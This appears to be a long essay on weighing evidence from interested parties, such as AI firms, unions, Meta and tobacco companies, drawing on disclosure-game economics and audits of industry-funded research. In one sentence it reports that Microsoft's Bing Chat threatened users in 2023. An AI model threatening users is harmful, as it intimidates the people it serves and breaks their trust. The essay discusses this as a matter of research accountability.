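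Sterne's position is harder to defend for studies of AI's effects. Drug trials have public registries, regulators who see unpublished data and a standard list of flaws to look for. A consultancy's forecast of AI's effect on growth usually has none of these, so an analyst who ignores the funder has fewer other ways to detect bias.

### Careers, causes and beliefs

If money counts against a study, careers, causes and favourite theories arguably should too. Money is easier to see because journals ask about it. A reader who discounts only for money therefore unfairly favours people whose interests are harder to see, which is one reason to drop the discount altogether.

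Judging a study by its method alone does not keep interests out of the judgment if the reader has interests too. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists who met with drug company representatives or received drug company funding found an invented trial more credible than their colleagues did, regardless of what the summary disclosed.

Bero and Quinn Grundy answered the symmetry argument in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016). A researcher can refuse a consulting fee, and a journal can set rules about it, but nobody can give up their beliefs, training and experience. Bero and Grundy argued that treating the two alike confuses the rules for conflicts that institutions can do something about, and could exclude people from research because of who they are. They would handle nonfinancial interests by having researchers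 be open about their perspectives and by including a wider mix of researchers.

This is a good argument about rules, but it doesn't settle how much to believe a study, because an unavoidable bias distorts an estimate as much as a chosen one. A stronger reason for treating money differently is that it tends to bias results in one direction. AI firms all gain from good news about AI, whereas economists' theories differ, so some of their errors may cancel out. That reason doesn't hold when a whole field shares a belief. The distinction is also less clear outside universities. Staff at campaign groups and unions earn their living from the cause, so their forecasts of job losses involve both kinds of interest.

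The best-known case of discredited research on AI's effects had no interested sponsor. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to its 1,018 research scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two of MIT's most prominent economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper.

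Both later took a computer scientist's doubts about the paper to MIT, which investigated. In May 2025 the university announced, in *Assuring an accurate research record*, that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said the author was no longer at the university.

The study's weak point was its data, which belonged to an unnamed company and which other researchers could not inspect. Discounting the study for its funder would not have caught the problem, because there was no funder. Judging the method would not have caught it either, at least from reading the paper, since a randomised rollout is about the best design an economist can hope for.

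### When only the company has the data

Sometimes the choice is between an interested party's figures and a guess. Anthropic knows how much computing it used to train its Claude models, but outsiders have to estimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

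An outsider might estimate the total like this:

operations = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved

A hypothetical model trained for 90 days on 40,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 35% of its peak, would use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. With 30,000 chips, it would use 8 × 10²⁵. Outsiders have to infer the number of chips from news reports and company announcements, and any error in that number causes a proportional error in their estimate. If Kaplan is right, people with no stake in the matter were repeatedly wrong in the same direction, so their independence did not make up for the missing data.

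Anthropic has reasons to prefer a low figure for training compute. A low figure makes its researchers look efficient, and it matters legally because California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For now, outsiders can check only whether the company's figure is plausible given the chips and time Anthropic seems to have had.

Better checks are possible. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that companies which supply computing could verify how much a developer used without exposing its secrets. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic and have also invested in it, so they would be interested parties too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, including its chip-hours and the model involved, for auditors to inspect. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that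 extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried. A simpler step would be for Anthropic to publish exact totals for a few retired models, so that outside estimators could see how far off they had been.

OpenAI went further in November 2026 by publishing figures that others could analyse for its models' loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledging that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

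Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made their own calculation from the 13 models in the record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, the probability that a model gave to the right continuation was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

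Publishing the data also let people disagree about what it meant. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, part of the acceleration is catching up, and projecting the steeper line into 2027 would be a mistake. METR and gw could have this argument without taking a view on OpenAI's motives.

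Outsiders have to take OpenAI's numbers on trust. The test text comes from the company's own code, so they cannot rerun the test, confirm that the text stayed out of the training data or find out whether the list of models is complete. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because Pachocki proposed loss as a basis for shared limits on AI development, and a company that supplies the measure can choose one that suits it. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve, but the two companies' curves can be compared properly only if both use the same text. A public test text, with a trusted third party running the models, would fix much of this.

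Outside evaluators may see evidence that readers cannot. Anthropic let METR study how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

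A reader cannot judge that assessment by its method alone, because much of what the method produced is missing. The reader also has to decide how far to trust METR, which needs Anthropic's cooperation to do such work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Those evaluators could judge the method and look for unpublished results. Everyone else would still have to ask who the evaluators were and what they stood to lose by reporting bad news.

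## The case for setting opposed interests against each other

Readers can discount a study or check its method themselves, or they can let its producer's opponents look for flaws. A union has a strong motive to find flaws in an AI firm's productivity study, and the firm has just as strong a motive to find them in the union's forecast of job losses. Trials with opposing lawyers rest on this idea. So does a common defence of a free press, which the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) state as the claim that people's beliefs move towards the truth when they hear more points of view.

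Opponents may also look harder for evidence than neutral investigators do. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes a 1999 result by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole about an employer who cannot see how much effort researchers put in and can only tie their pay to the final decision. The employer does better with two advocates who have opposed interests than with one unbiased researcher, because an advocate needs evidence to win.

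The best-known analysis of setting opposed interests against each other is *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts 1985, published in a journal in 1986). Milgrom and Roberts asked when a decision maker can rely on people who want a particular decision, and they started with a case in which the reader needs no opponent. Part of their answer is that a suspicious reader can learn a great deal from a party's silence.

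### How silence gives a party away

Suppose a laboratory has given each AI assistant on the market a score from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common. Each firm knows its own score and can publish the laboratory's certificate or keep quiet, but it cannot forge a certificate. Buyers know that every firm has a score, and they pay more when they expect a higher one.

1. If every firm kept quiet, buyers would expect the average score, 3. A firm with a 4 or a 5 would earn more by publishing, so it publishes.
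2. Buyers can now work out that a silent firm has a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A firm with a 3 therefore publishes.
3. The silent firms now have a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so a firm with a 2 publishes.
4. Only firms with a 1 are left. Buyers read silence as a 1, and these firms have nothing to gain by publishing.

The buyers end up knowing every score without trusting any firm. Economists call this process unravelling, and *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) traces it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and by Milgrom.

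The result requires that the firm cannot lie, that buyers know what it could have shown them and which way it wants to push them, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that such sophisticated, well-informed readers do not need competition between parties. Competition can help other readers when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the reader is trying to advance the parties' own interests.

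Suppose naive buyers always assume that a silent firm has a 3. A firm with a 1 or a 2 could then hide it by staying silent. Now add a rival that has copies of all the certificates and gains when buyers think less of the firm's assistant. The firm publishes a 4 or a 5, and the rival publishes a 1 or a 2. Neither publishes a 3, but buyers assume a 3 when they see nothing, so they are always right. Gentzkow and Kamenica show more generally that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

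In the other situation, a ministry wants the licensing scheme with the largest combined benefit for publishers and AI firms. If it chooses a worse scheme out of ignorance, the combined benefit is smaller, so at least one side is worse off than it would be under the best scheme and has a reason to show the ministry its evidence. This incentive does not protect anyone whose interests the ministry has left out of the total.

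### Why parties still get away with silence

Real readers are less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple version of the disclosure game. The players with private information published good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players who had to guess that information were not sceptical enough when it was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

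Even a perfectly rational reader can be stuck if a party may have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a common theme of earlier models: unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence a party holds and the party cannot prove that it has none. In the example, suppose that only 50 of every 100 firms have had their assistant scored. The 50 others are silent because they have no certificate, and their assistants would average 3. If the 20 firms with a 1 or a 2 hide among them, buyers should expect a silent firm's assistant to be worth

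(50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) / 70 = 2.57.

A firm with a score of 2 now gains by hiding it, while a firm with a 3 still publishes. If 90 of the 100 firms have been scored, hiding pays only for the 18 firms with a 1, and buyers should estimate a silent firm's score at (10 × 3 + 18 × 1) / 28 = 1.71. The more likely a firm is to have a certificate, the lower buyers should rate it if it stays silent.

Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, extended this to evidence of any complexity, such as a file of customer reviews, test results and sales figures. A party with a full file may be able to pass it off as a thinner one by leaving something out. One reader expects more evidence than another if, for every such pair of files, they think the full file more likely relative to the thinner one than the other reader does. A party gets a worse reception from the reader who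 expects more evidence, whatever it shows and whatever the reader is deciding. It gets a better reception if the reader thinks it more likely to be honest. Rappoport's rule would explain why, in an earlier American study, jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence.

For AI, this suggests that an analyst should adjust their scepticism to what a party could have measured. An AI company with logs of millions of conversations can probably tell whether customers abandon its assistant after a month. If its productivity report omits this, the omission is a reason for more scepticism. The same omission in a small charity's report may only mean that the charity had no way to find out.

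Yes-or-no decisions also weaken the pressure to disclose. According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), full disclosure requires a reader who responds to every small improvement in the evidence. In the earlier market where every firm has a score, suppose a hospital will buy an assistant if it expects a score of at least 3. If every firm is silent, the hospital expects exactly 3 and buys. Firms with a 4 or a 5 then gain nothing by publishing, so unravelling never starts. A minister deciding whether to pass a bill is in a similar position to the hospital.

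### When a rival does not help

Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that competition can reduce the information that reaches the public. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of consumers. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better for them. The other half buy only if a drug has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company can either publish nothing or let every consumer find out whether its own drug works well for them. The table shows the share of all consumers who would buy from company A and from company B.

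| | B publishes nothing | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| A publishes | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

If only A publishes, it wins the 20% of consumers its drug suits, and the other 80% of those who always buy go to B. A therefore loses sales by publishing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent, although each would sell more if both published. If they were allowed to collude, they would publish everything.

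The outcome changes if each company can also publish results about the other's drug. Each would then want to expose its rival, and everything could become public. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that one condition is necessary to guarantee that competing parties, whatever each of them wants, reveal no less than they would by colluding. Each party must be able, whatever the others do, to bring about any fuller disclosure that all of them could achieve together. Two AI firms that each hold usage data only for their own product do not meet this condition.

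Their model also assumes that evidence costs nothing, that all parties publish at the same time and that no party can obscure another's evidence. If parties take turns instead, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking the other. For example, a firm might not publish a finding that embarrasses a union if it expects the union to respond with one that damages the firm more.

The effect of adding another party also depends on the costs of publishing and hiding evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who cannot lie and who may or may not have evidence, with no two holding the same evidence. If neither publishing nor hiding costs anything, an extra party adds its own evidence but does not change what the others disclose. The rival with copies of the certificates forces the truth out only because it holds the same evidence as the firm.

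If hiding evidence is costly, an extra party makes the others disclose more. A party that is undecided about hiding a result will do so only if silence leaves readers with a more favourable view than the party knows to be true. It expects another source to move readers back towards the truth, so it gains less from hiding. If publishing is costly, an extra party makes the others disclose less. Readers judge a party too harshly when it stays silent to save the cost, and that party can hope that someone else's evidence will correct them without it having to publish. Kartik and colleagues found that an extra party can then leave readers worse off overall, even if its interests are opposed to the first party's.

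Publishing information can hurt a firm, and withholding it can lead to a penalty. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report because the details could help other AI developers. In 2015, a US regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. A similar penalty for AI firms that hide harmful results would also make their opponents more useful.

### When parties can exaggerate

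Everything so far assumes that a party can hide evidence but not misstate it. A forecaster, however, can stretch an assumption about adoption or pay without anyone being able to prove a lie. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two fully informed parties with opposed interests who each report a number to a reader choosing between two options. They can exaggerate, but larger exaggerations harm them more, for example by damaging their credibility.

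In the outcomes that Vaccari considers most plausible, the reader is only partly informed. When the truth clearly favours one option, both parties report it honestly. When the case is closer, each party sometimes exaggerates, so the reader will sometimes choose wrongly. In theory, there are other outcomes in which the reader always chooses correctly, but they depend on the reader interpreting unexpected reports in implausible ways.

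A second party can bring distortions of its own. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one biased source with two that lean in opposite directions. The second source helps the reader if it has enough to lose by exaggerating, because it then restrains the first without misleading the reader much itself. But a sufficiently sceptical reader can learn almost everything from a single source and do better than with two. An AI firm's critics are therefore most useful when exaggerating would damage their reputations too.

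Vaccari applied the same model to courts in an earlier version, *Competition in Signaling* (2022). Economists had already shown that opposing lawyers inform a court better than a single investigator if all the evidence is verifiable. Vaccari found that the investigator may do better if it is not.

### Registers, shared data and joint tests

A public register of studies lets readers see what a party could have shown them. In the example with 50 scored firms, a register of who had been scored would restore unravelling, because a scored firm that stayed silent could no longer pass for one of the 50 unscored firms. Registers work best for separate trials with a clear start, and less well for a company whose internal dashboards produce results every day. An analyst should therefore assume that such a company already knows the answers to obvious questions.

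Publishing the raw data lets others check a study's claims, which makes exaggerating riskier. It also helps to meet Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition, since an opponent with the same data can publish any analysis that the owner left out. AI firms may reasonably refuse to release customers' conversations, but they could let a critic's analysts run calculations on the data without taking copies away. The critic should be free to choose the calculations, since otherwise the firm still controls which results are published.

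In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them, often with a neutral arbiter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the practice, took part in a well-known example about income and happiness. He and the economist Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then re-examined Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their joint 2023 paper concluded that happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth. Each side had been partly right, but neither side's earlier analysis had shown this pattern.

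An AI firm and a union could do something similar. Suppose the firm predicts that its assistant will cut the time spent on each insurance claim by 10% without reducing junior hiring, and the union predicts that junior hiring will fall by at least 5%. Before anyone sees any data, they could agree to introduce the assistant in randomly chosen offices first, count hires from payroll records, wait 18 months, and publish the result whatever it is. Neither side could then choose the comparison, the measure or whether to publish to suit its interests. The two could still avoid a question that both find awkward.

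### Splitting the difference

Readers who take the midpoint of two opposed estimates will get the right answer only if the two sides are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose AI will actually cost copyright holders £100 million a year, but the rights holders forecast £500 million and the technology firms forecast £80 million. The midpoint is £290 million, nearly three times the true loss. If both forecasts are too high or both are too low, the true figure does not lie between them.

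Taking the midpoint also rewards exaggeration. Each extra £100 million that the rights holders claim moves it by £50 million, so the result favours the side more willing to exaggerate.

Vaccari's model shows how a reader should weigh the two sides instead. Suppose a minister will change a law if the change would bring a net gain. If the true gain were zero, supporters of the change could claim a gain of up to £10 billion before exaggerating hurt them more than winning would help them, while its opponents could claim a loss of only up to £2 billion. If each side makes its largest claim, the midpoint is a gain of £4 billion, but the minister should be undecided, because the two claims carry equal weight. The midpoint leads to the right choice only if the two sides have similar stakes and would be hurt about equally by exaggerating.

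When studies from opposed interests differ, it is useful to ask which assumptions cause the difference, because the totals alone don't show what evidence would help resolve it. Suppose a vendor forecasts that AI will save 6% of all working time, assuming that 60% of tasks are exposed to it, half of firms will adopt it and it will save 20% of the time on each exposed task. A critic agrees about the 60% but assumes 20% adoption and a 10% time saving, which gives 1.2%. The vendor's figure is five times the critic's. The adoption assumption accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the time saving for a factor of 2. An official survey of firms could narrow the disagreement about adoption, and a randomised trial could narrow the one about time saved.

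### Unequal budgets and missing parties

Opponents seldom have equal resources. A technology company can commission ten reports while a group of illustrators struggles to pay for one, and the ten can draw attention away from a better one. The richer side may also find it easier to cover the costs of publishing. Criticism is cheaper than original research, which helps the weaker side a little. For example, the consultancy review promoted by the News Media Association challenged three economic reports at once. Free access to the data and models behind a published forecast would make such reviews even cheaper.

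Some people affected by AI have nobody to sponsor research on their behalf. Freelance translators, for example, may have no union large enough to commission a study, and people who phone a call centre have no trade body to measure whether the chatbot solves their problem. A dispute between the AI vendor and the call centre's union will probably be about jobs and savings. The union might raise service quality when it helps its case, but neither side has a steady interest in measuring it.

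Parties that oppose each other on policy can also have an interest in the same factual claim. A vendor wants customers to believe that its software can do half of an office worker's tasks, and a union that wants stronger protection for workers may want ministers to believe the same thing. If the real share is a tenth, neither gains by saying so. Their agreement on the higher figure then shows only that it serves them both, although agreement between opponents looks like strong evidence. A study that could find the lower figure would need a funder that doesn't benefit from the higher one.

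## The case for keeping interested parties out of the evidence

Discounting a study, checking its method and setting its producer against a rival all deal with studies that already exist. People who want interested parties kept out argue that this is too late, because money and access to data have already shaped which studies get done. Suppose an AI company pays for fifty studies of how much time its assistant saves, and nobody pays for a study of what happens to customers when the assistant is wrong. Readers won't learn what happens to those customers, however heavily they discount the fifty studies.

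### How funding can mislead a field of honest scientists

In 2017 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose methods already suit it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, describe how the computer model works:

1. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments. One works 50% of the time. The other, which suits the company, works 45% of the time.
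2. Each scientist tests whichever treatment seems better, then updates that opinion using the results and those of colleagues.
3. Methods differ, so the same treatment succeeds more often in some laboratories than in others. The model draws each scientist's success rate at random from a bell curve around the true rate, and a wider curve means more varied methods.
4. The company funds the scientists whose methods favour its treatment by more than a set margin. Those scientists can then run more tests.
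5. Over time some scientists leave the field and new ones join.

Although no scientist cheated or changed methods to please the company, modest funding quickly pulled the community away from the better treatment. The effect was stronger when methods varied more, because the company had more of them to choose from.

Some invented numbers show why. Twenty scientists each test the company's drug on 10 patients. Sixteen use methods that show its true success rate of 45%, and four use a more generous measure that shows 60%. The pooled rate is 48%, which is worse than the rival's 50%. The company then pays the four to test 20 more patients each, and the pooled rate becomes

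(120 × 0.60 + 160 × 0.45) / 280 = 51%.

With 100 more patients each, it would be 56%.

Public money may not correct this. The four scientists now have the most results, so an agency that rewards productive researchers will probably fund them too. Holman and Bruner found that merit-based public grants made the bias worse. Grants helped only if the agency ignored industry-funded work when judging a scientist's output, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that an agency could reliably identify that work.

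Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also objected that the company in the model knows from the start which scientists will give it good results. In their own version, with 100 scientists, the company has to find out by funding scientists and seeing what they report. The company still disrupted the scientists' agreement on the truth, and when methods varied a lot it could move them to the opposite conclusion. Adding a funder that picked scientists at random weakened the effect, so they suggest exploring lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check.

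The scientists in these simulations are too trusting. In the version with 100 scientists, they add up everyone's results without considering the methods behind them, whereas real scientists often argue about methods. The simulations show that industrial selection could work, but not how often it does.

### Heart drugs and asbestos

Holman and Bruner's real example is a class of drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Arrhythmias often precede death after a heart attack, so some researchers expected the drugs to save lives, while others doubted it. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), companies funded studies that measured whether the drugs reduced arrhythmias, but not studies that measured deaths. The drugs did suppress arrhythmias, but large trials from the late 1980s onward showed that they also killed people.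 By then, thousands of patients had died.

In an article for the James Lind Library, John Hampton, a cardiologist who ran a trial of one such drug, lorcainide, blamed the delay on medical fashion and unpublished results. Hampton's team set out in 1980 to measure arrhythmias, because everyone assumed that a drug had to suppress them to save lives. Nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 on a placebo. Chance alone would produce a split that bad for the drug less than once in 100 trials, but the team had not planned to compare deaths and dismissed the difference as luck. Several journals rejected the paper, and it was not published until 1993.

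Hampton's account doesn't rule out industrial selection, since a company can only select from methods that scientists already use. But it suggests that the field would have made much of the mistake without industry's help. A reader could also have caught the error by looking at the method, because a study of heart rhythm provides little evidence about survival.

The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues explain that the industry wanted evidence of other causes of lung cancer, to draw attention away from cigarettes. Hueper's finding was correct, so checking his method would not have helped, and a reader who discounted the finding because of its funding would have become less accurate. The industry changed the balance of research on lung cancer, which no reader can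 see in a single paper. This is probably the best argument for acting on funding before the studies exist.

### Meta's research on its own platforms

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies also practise industrial selection, and that controlling the data gives them more ways to do it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a large study of the 2020 US election. The two academics who led the outside team already had ties to Meta and could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing project. Meta also had to approve every experiment. The observer invited to oversee the project called this arrangement "independence by permission".

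Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compared the standards of proof that Meta's researchers used for good and bad news. A result usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value, the chance of a result at least that large when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. In a paper on Facebook and users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1, but they used 0.05 for Facebook's effect on voter turnout.

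The election study used a stricter standard than the well-being paper. Anyone who tests 20 effects that don't exist has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the 0.05 level (1 − 0.95²⁰), so careful researchers require stronger evidence when they run many tests. In one experiment, people who stopped using the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after correction for the number of tests, and the researchers reported the result as not significant. Under the well-being paper's standard, it would have counted as an effect even after the correction.

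The correction was good practice, and the well-being paper dates from 2010, when standards in the field were looser, so the mismatch may not have been strategic. A reader can also fix it by applying one threshold to both papers, without excluding anyone.

While the election study was running, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public. The measures reduced the amount of such content, so the researchers were observing a cleaner platform than usual. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in factories only while someone measures the pollution. An experiment under those conditions could find little harm from a feed that does more harm in normal times. Meta had good reason to remove harmful content around an election, but the published papers should have mentioned the measures and did not.

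The researchers had preregistered their studies, and the project cited this as assurance that it had not hidden results. Preregistration didn't reveal the 63 measures because it commits researchers to a plan but doesn't stop the company from changing its product. Reviewers can compare a paper with its plan, but they cannot spot a product change that neither mentions. One of the studies also disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan, so readers were used to them.

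Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar risk in a newer project on teenagers' well-being, which Meta runs with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. Four outside laboratories will get data on teenage users but are not allowed to ask what content those teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had already found that content "adjacent" to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers. Under that restriction, the outside laboratories could not find this difference however well they did their work.

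### Who writes and edits the research

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) audited 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals to find out how common industry ties are. The team searched public records for funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment by them, or joint work with their staff. They checked the funding and employment ties by hand, and counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three to five years.

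| Share of articles | |
|---|---|
| Authors had a tie that they should have disclosed | 49% |
| Tie was visible somewhere in the article | 20% |
| Article had an explicit declaration of competing interests | 13% |

Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Only 21% of authors had ties, but those with six or more papers in these journals almost always did.

Academics rather than journal staff edited 167 of the papers, and 35% of those papers had an editor with a recent tie to one of the four companies. None of the published articles disclosed the editor's tie. Of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published, about 30% also had recent ties.

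The team then estimated how many papers had no ties at any stage. Authors or editors had known ties in 194 of the 295 papers. For the other 101, the team assumed two anonymous reviewers each and used the named reviewers to estimate how often at least one would have a tie. This brought the share of papers with ties to about 80%, so at most one in five was independent at every stage. Applying the 30% rate to two reviewers per paper instead gives 83%.

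"Not independent" is a broad label here. The most common tie was joint work with a company's staff, and a paper about Twitter counts as tied if one of its authors recently co-wrote something with a Microsoft researcher. Reviewers who agreed to be named may also differ from those who stayed anonymous. But the search probably missed many ties. The team checked editors' CVs and found that public records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

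The audit found that industry ties were most common in research on how users share misinformation and least common in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern fits industrial selection, but it would also appear if researchers who care about misinformation need more company data. The team acknowledges that it cannot tell whether companies change researchers' interests or choose researchers who already have the interests they favor. The audit also did not test whether papers with industry ties reach conclusions that suit the companies.

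The auditors have stakes too. One was senior personnel on a Meta grant in 2018, though he received no money from it, and two belong to a research centre that has received funding from Microsoft. All four had already argued in print that industry distorts the field, so a low figure would have embarrassed them. They have not released their data or the core of their code because doing so would identify individual researchers. That is a fair reason, but outsiders must therefore take the central figures partly on trust, and the team makes the same complaint about Meta.

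### When a demand for evidence helps the industry

If governments must wait for strong evidence before they regulate, companies that shape the evidence gain influence over the law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument about AI in response to calls for "evidence-based" policy. California governor Gavin Newsom made such a call in 2024, when he vetoed an AI safety bill and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence.

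They argue first that the record is incomplete. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have not happened yet. Unless a rule requires it, companies have a reason not to write down what they know, since a court may later read it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report possible dangers by email. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to miss the risks that companies have the least reason to study.

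They also point out that in 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that opponents of climate policy made similar arguments in 1990. They found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

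The comparison with tobacco shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular call is one. Some of the people Casper and colleagues quote, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are academics with arguments of their own. A very low standard of proof would create the opposite problem by favouring whoever produced the most alarming forecast.

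Casper and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures.

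Casper and colleagues describe the cost of process rules such as registration as "practically negligible" beside the risks. They don't measure either, and researchers who assess AI systems would gain work and access from several of the measures. Separating process rules from other rules is still useful, because it shifts the question from whether the evidence is strong enough to who must produce it, which is often the companies. Casper and colleagues would therefore use the law to bring interested parties' information into the record rather than keep it out.

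### Two attempts at exclusion

The strictest official rule is probably Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial interests. The 2008 guidelines for the article treat the conflict between the industry and public health as irreconcilable. They advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to refuse partnerships with them.

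Even this rule doesn't exclude the industry's data. Under the same guidelines, governments should require tobacco companies to report their production, revenues, marketing and lobbying. The rule also depends on a judgement that would be hard to apply to AI, because a health ministry wants people to stop smoking, whereas most governments want people to use AI and need the companies' cooperation for that.

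Judges can also exclude evidence after the fact. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and a jury later awarded billions of dollars in punitive damages against Exxon. According to Grist's *Academics Up in Arms Over Exxon-Funded Research*, Exxon hired at least nine academics after the spill, and they published 13 papers. In its 1997 appeal, Exxon cited some of these articles without disclosing that it had paid for them. Some of the research used mock juries, in which different groups of volunteers heard the same case. One of the researchers was Daniel Kahneman, who later took part in the joint study of income and happiness.

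The case, *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, reached the US Supreme Court in 2008. Justice David Souter wrote of the studies in footnote 17 that "we decline to rely on it" because Exxon had partly funded the research, according to ABA Journal's *Souter's 'Great Mystery Footnote' Disses Exxon-Funded Research*. But Souter also wrote of the "stark unpredictability" of punitive damages, as the studies had found, and the Court threw out the $2.5 billion award then in force. ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected* reported critics' view that he had adopted the studies' approach while disclaiming them. If they are right, the exclusion did Exxon no harm. It also meant that the Court did not have to explain whether the research was any good.

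Epstein and Clarke, in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, argue that courts should judge research as scientists do, by whether it is reliable, valid and transparent, and not solely by whether an interested party paid for it. The mock jury studies could at least have been tested openly in this way, because other researchers can repeat them with new volunteers. Researchers outside Meta cannot repeat the studies of the 2020 election.

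### What exclusion would throw away

The companies alone hold much of the data on how people use AI and social media, so excluding them would leave many questions unanswered. The journals in the 2026 audit would have lost about half their social media papers if they had refused authors with ties to the four companies. The remaining researchers would have far less money. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, most of it presumably on products, while US federal grants for misinformation research came to $267 million over four years.

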